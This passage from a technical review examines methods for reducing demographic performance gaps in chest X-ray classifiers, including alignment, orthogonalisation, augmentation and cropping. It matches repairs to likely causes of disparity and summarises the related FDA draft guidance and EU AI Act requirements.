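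Parikh and colleagues' results help to explain the failures. If the prevalence in each group changes after the move but ill and healthy patients in each group look the same as before, class-conditional invariance still holds but marginal invariance does not. In an experiment on tabular data, they trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups, then tested them on data where prevalence differed by increasing amounts. Under marginal alignment, the gap between groups in the share of people flagged rose from 2 percentage points to 19. Under class-conditional alignment, the gap in error rates stayed between 3 and 5 points. A new hospital usually has different scanners as well, and neither kind of invariance is guaranteed to hold when the scanners change.

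Their results also cast doubt on Yang and colleagues' explanation for why DANN gave the best fairness at other hospitals. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the removal of demographic information, but they measured that information with logistic regression, which can miss nonlinear traces of the kind Parikh and colleagues found. DANN may have helped for another reason. A developer can still use low demographic encoding to choose between models that perform equally well, but this doesn't replace testing at the new hospital.

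### Orthogonalisation, augmentation and cropping

Several simpler methods reduce demographic information without training the model to remove it. Orthogonalisation, which Weber and colleagues applied to chest X-rays, regresses a finished embedding on age, sex and race and keeps the residuals. On one encoder's MIMIC embeddings, this lowered the AUROC for predicting sex from 0.98 to 0.51. Regressing the corrected disease predictions on the three attributes also gave coefficients of exactly zero and p-values of 1. This does not show that the information has gone, because any linear function of the residuals is uncorrelated with the attributes by construction. Weber and colleagues used only linear probes, and a nonlinear one might still recover sex.

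The method is also awkward to use in a hospital. It needs every new patient's age, sex and race, and the published version refits the regression to each batch of new patients. With a single patient, the regression would fit perfectly and leave an embedding of zeros. Reusing the coefficients from the training data would avoid this, but would not guarantee zero correlation for new patients. The subgroup comparisons on MIMIC are also uncertain because the test set had only 257 patients, of whom 45 were Black and 7 were Asian.

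Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, instead distorted the X-rays by rotating them up to 90 degrees, slanting them, shrinking them and applying a fisheye effect, so that a network could rely less on fixed patterns. This method requires no demographic records. A hospital can also apply it to a finished model by averaging the model's predictions over several distorted copies of each image.

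When Wang and colleagues trained networks to recognise demographics from distorted images, the AUROC for identifying Black patients fell from 0.95 to 0.83, but for sex it fell only from 0.992 to 0.986. The abstract reports relative reductions in the disparities in the disease classifiers' error rates of 5% for race, 14% for age and 22% for sex. In absolute terms, the race gap fell from 5.5 points to 5.2, the age gap from 20.8 to 17.9 and the sex gap from 2.7 to 2.1. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Both versions of the model were tested on the same patients, so a paired comparison could have been more precise, but the paper does not report one. The AUROC gap between age groups grew slightly, from 0.114 to 0.125.

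Sutariya and Petersen tried three kinds of preprocessing in March 2026. They cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs, blacked out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, or evened out the local contrast. They trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested the models on CheXpert as well:

| CheXpert results | AUROC for race | AUROC for disease | Average AUROC gap between race groups |
|---|---|---|---|
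| No preprocessing | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropping | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacking out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Contrast adjustment | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Blacking out the surroundings hid race best but damaged diagnosis and left the gap unchanged. Cropping barely affected diagnosis, and the gap was 0.01 smaller, but without a confidence interval this is at most weak evidence that cropping helps. On MIMIC itself, cropping didn't change race recognition, and the gap was slightly larger. Cropping is still easy to try for a developer who is going to retrain anyway. Without preprocessing, the gap was 0.033 on MIMIC and 0.078 on CheXpert, so fairness again failed to transfer. Part of that increase may come from the balanced disease mix of the MIMIC test set.

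None of these three methods separates harmful demographic information from the signs of a disease that is more common in one group. Class-conditional alignment is meant to do this by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. Of the methods here, it has the strongest evidence for reducing error gaps, but it worsens calibration.

### Matching the response to the finding

The right repair depends on where the gap comes from:

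| Likely cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition differences | The gap shrinks when hospital, scanner or view is held fixed | Repair the site or scanner with the high error rate |
| Biased labels | Experts who relabel a sample find more mistakes in one group | Relabel the test set, then the training set |
| Shared threshold | AUROCs are similar, but one group has both more false alarms and more detected disease | Check calibration in each group, then review the threshold |
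| Shortcut | Fairness changes when developers vary how strongly the model encodes the attribute | Retrain, then test at another hospital |

If the disparity comes from differences in how the images were acquired, removing race from the embedding would target the wrong variable. A developer can instead standardise exposure and views, or adjust the model for each scanner. Sutariya and Petersen excluded side views and, as a simple precaution against missed labels, kept only the image with the most recorded diseases for each patient.

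Auditors should address label bias before any retraining, because they cannot use biased labels to measure whether a repair worked. Experts should relabel the images in random order, without seeing the patients' demographics. If doctors had missed the disease in 10% of the images labeled healthy in one group and 5% in the other, the experts would need to relabel about 430 of these images per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the disease is often invisible on an X-ray, they will also need follow-up scans or later diagnoses.

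A threshold problem is the easiest to repair, and Lotfinia and colleagues suspect one in many of their 117 models. If the scores overestimate risk in one group, recalibrating them may solve it. If the scores are accurate in both groups, separate thresholds would mean different decisions for patients with the same risk, and the hospital would have to know every patient's group. The people responsible for the patients should decide openly whether to use separate thresholds.

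Weakening the demographic encoding is a natural response to only one of the four causes, a shortcut. Shortcut testing can provide evidence of a shortcut before a developer decides to weaken the encoding. Balancing the training data may be enough, as it was for age in Brown and colleagues' effusion models. If it isn't, class-conditional alignment is better than marginal alignment when prevalence differs between groups.

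After any repair, the auditor should repeat the audit on patients whose data were not used to design the repair, and report each group's error rates as well as the gap between them. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% in one group and stays at 80% in the other, the gap disappears but no patient is better off. Yang and colleagues recommend continued monitoring of overall and per-group performance after a hospital starts using a model.

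### What the FDA and the EU AI Act ask for

The most specific document in the United States is the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It describes what manufacturers should submit when they seek permission to sell a device, and includes an appendix on validating performance. Its recommendations are nonbinding, and the draft is labeled "Not for Implementation".

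In a passage that Innolitics reprints, the draft encourages manufacturers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups. The law firm Fenwick, in *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, lists measures mentioned in the draft, including AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, along with subgroup analysis to check for bias. These are comparisons between groups, and the draft does not require a test of conditional independence.

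An FDA agenda lists the final version of the draft guidance on the B-list, the agency's second tier of planned guidance. In October 2026, Taylor reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. The draft therefore appears to have still not been final in late 2026.

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding law. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside conformity assessment. Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, where appropriate, the system's performance for the specific groups it is meant for. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the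 system's accuracy for those groups. The European Commission has since proposed changes to how and when these duties apply to medical devices, so a manufacturer needs to check the current dates.

The Act does not prescribe a conditional test either. Under both texts, a manufacturer could report sensitivity by sex, age and race without comparing patients from the same hospital.
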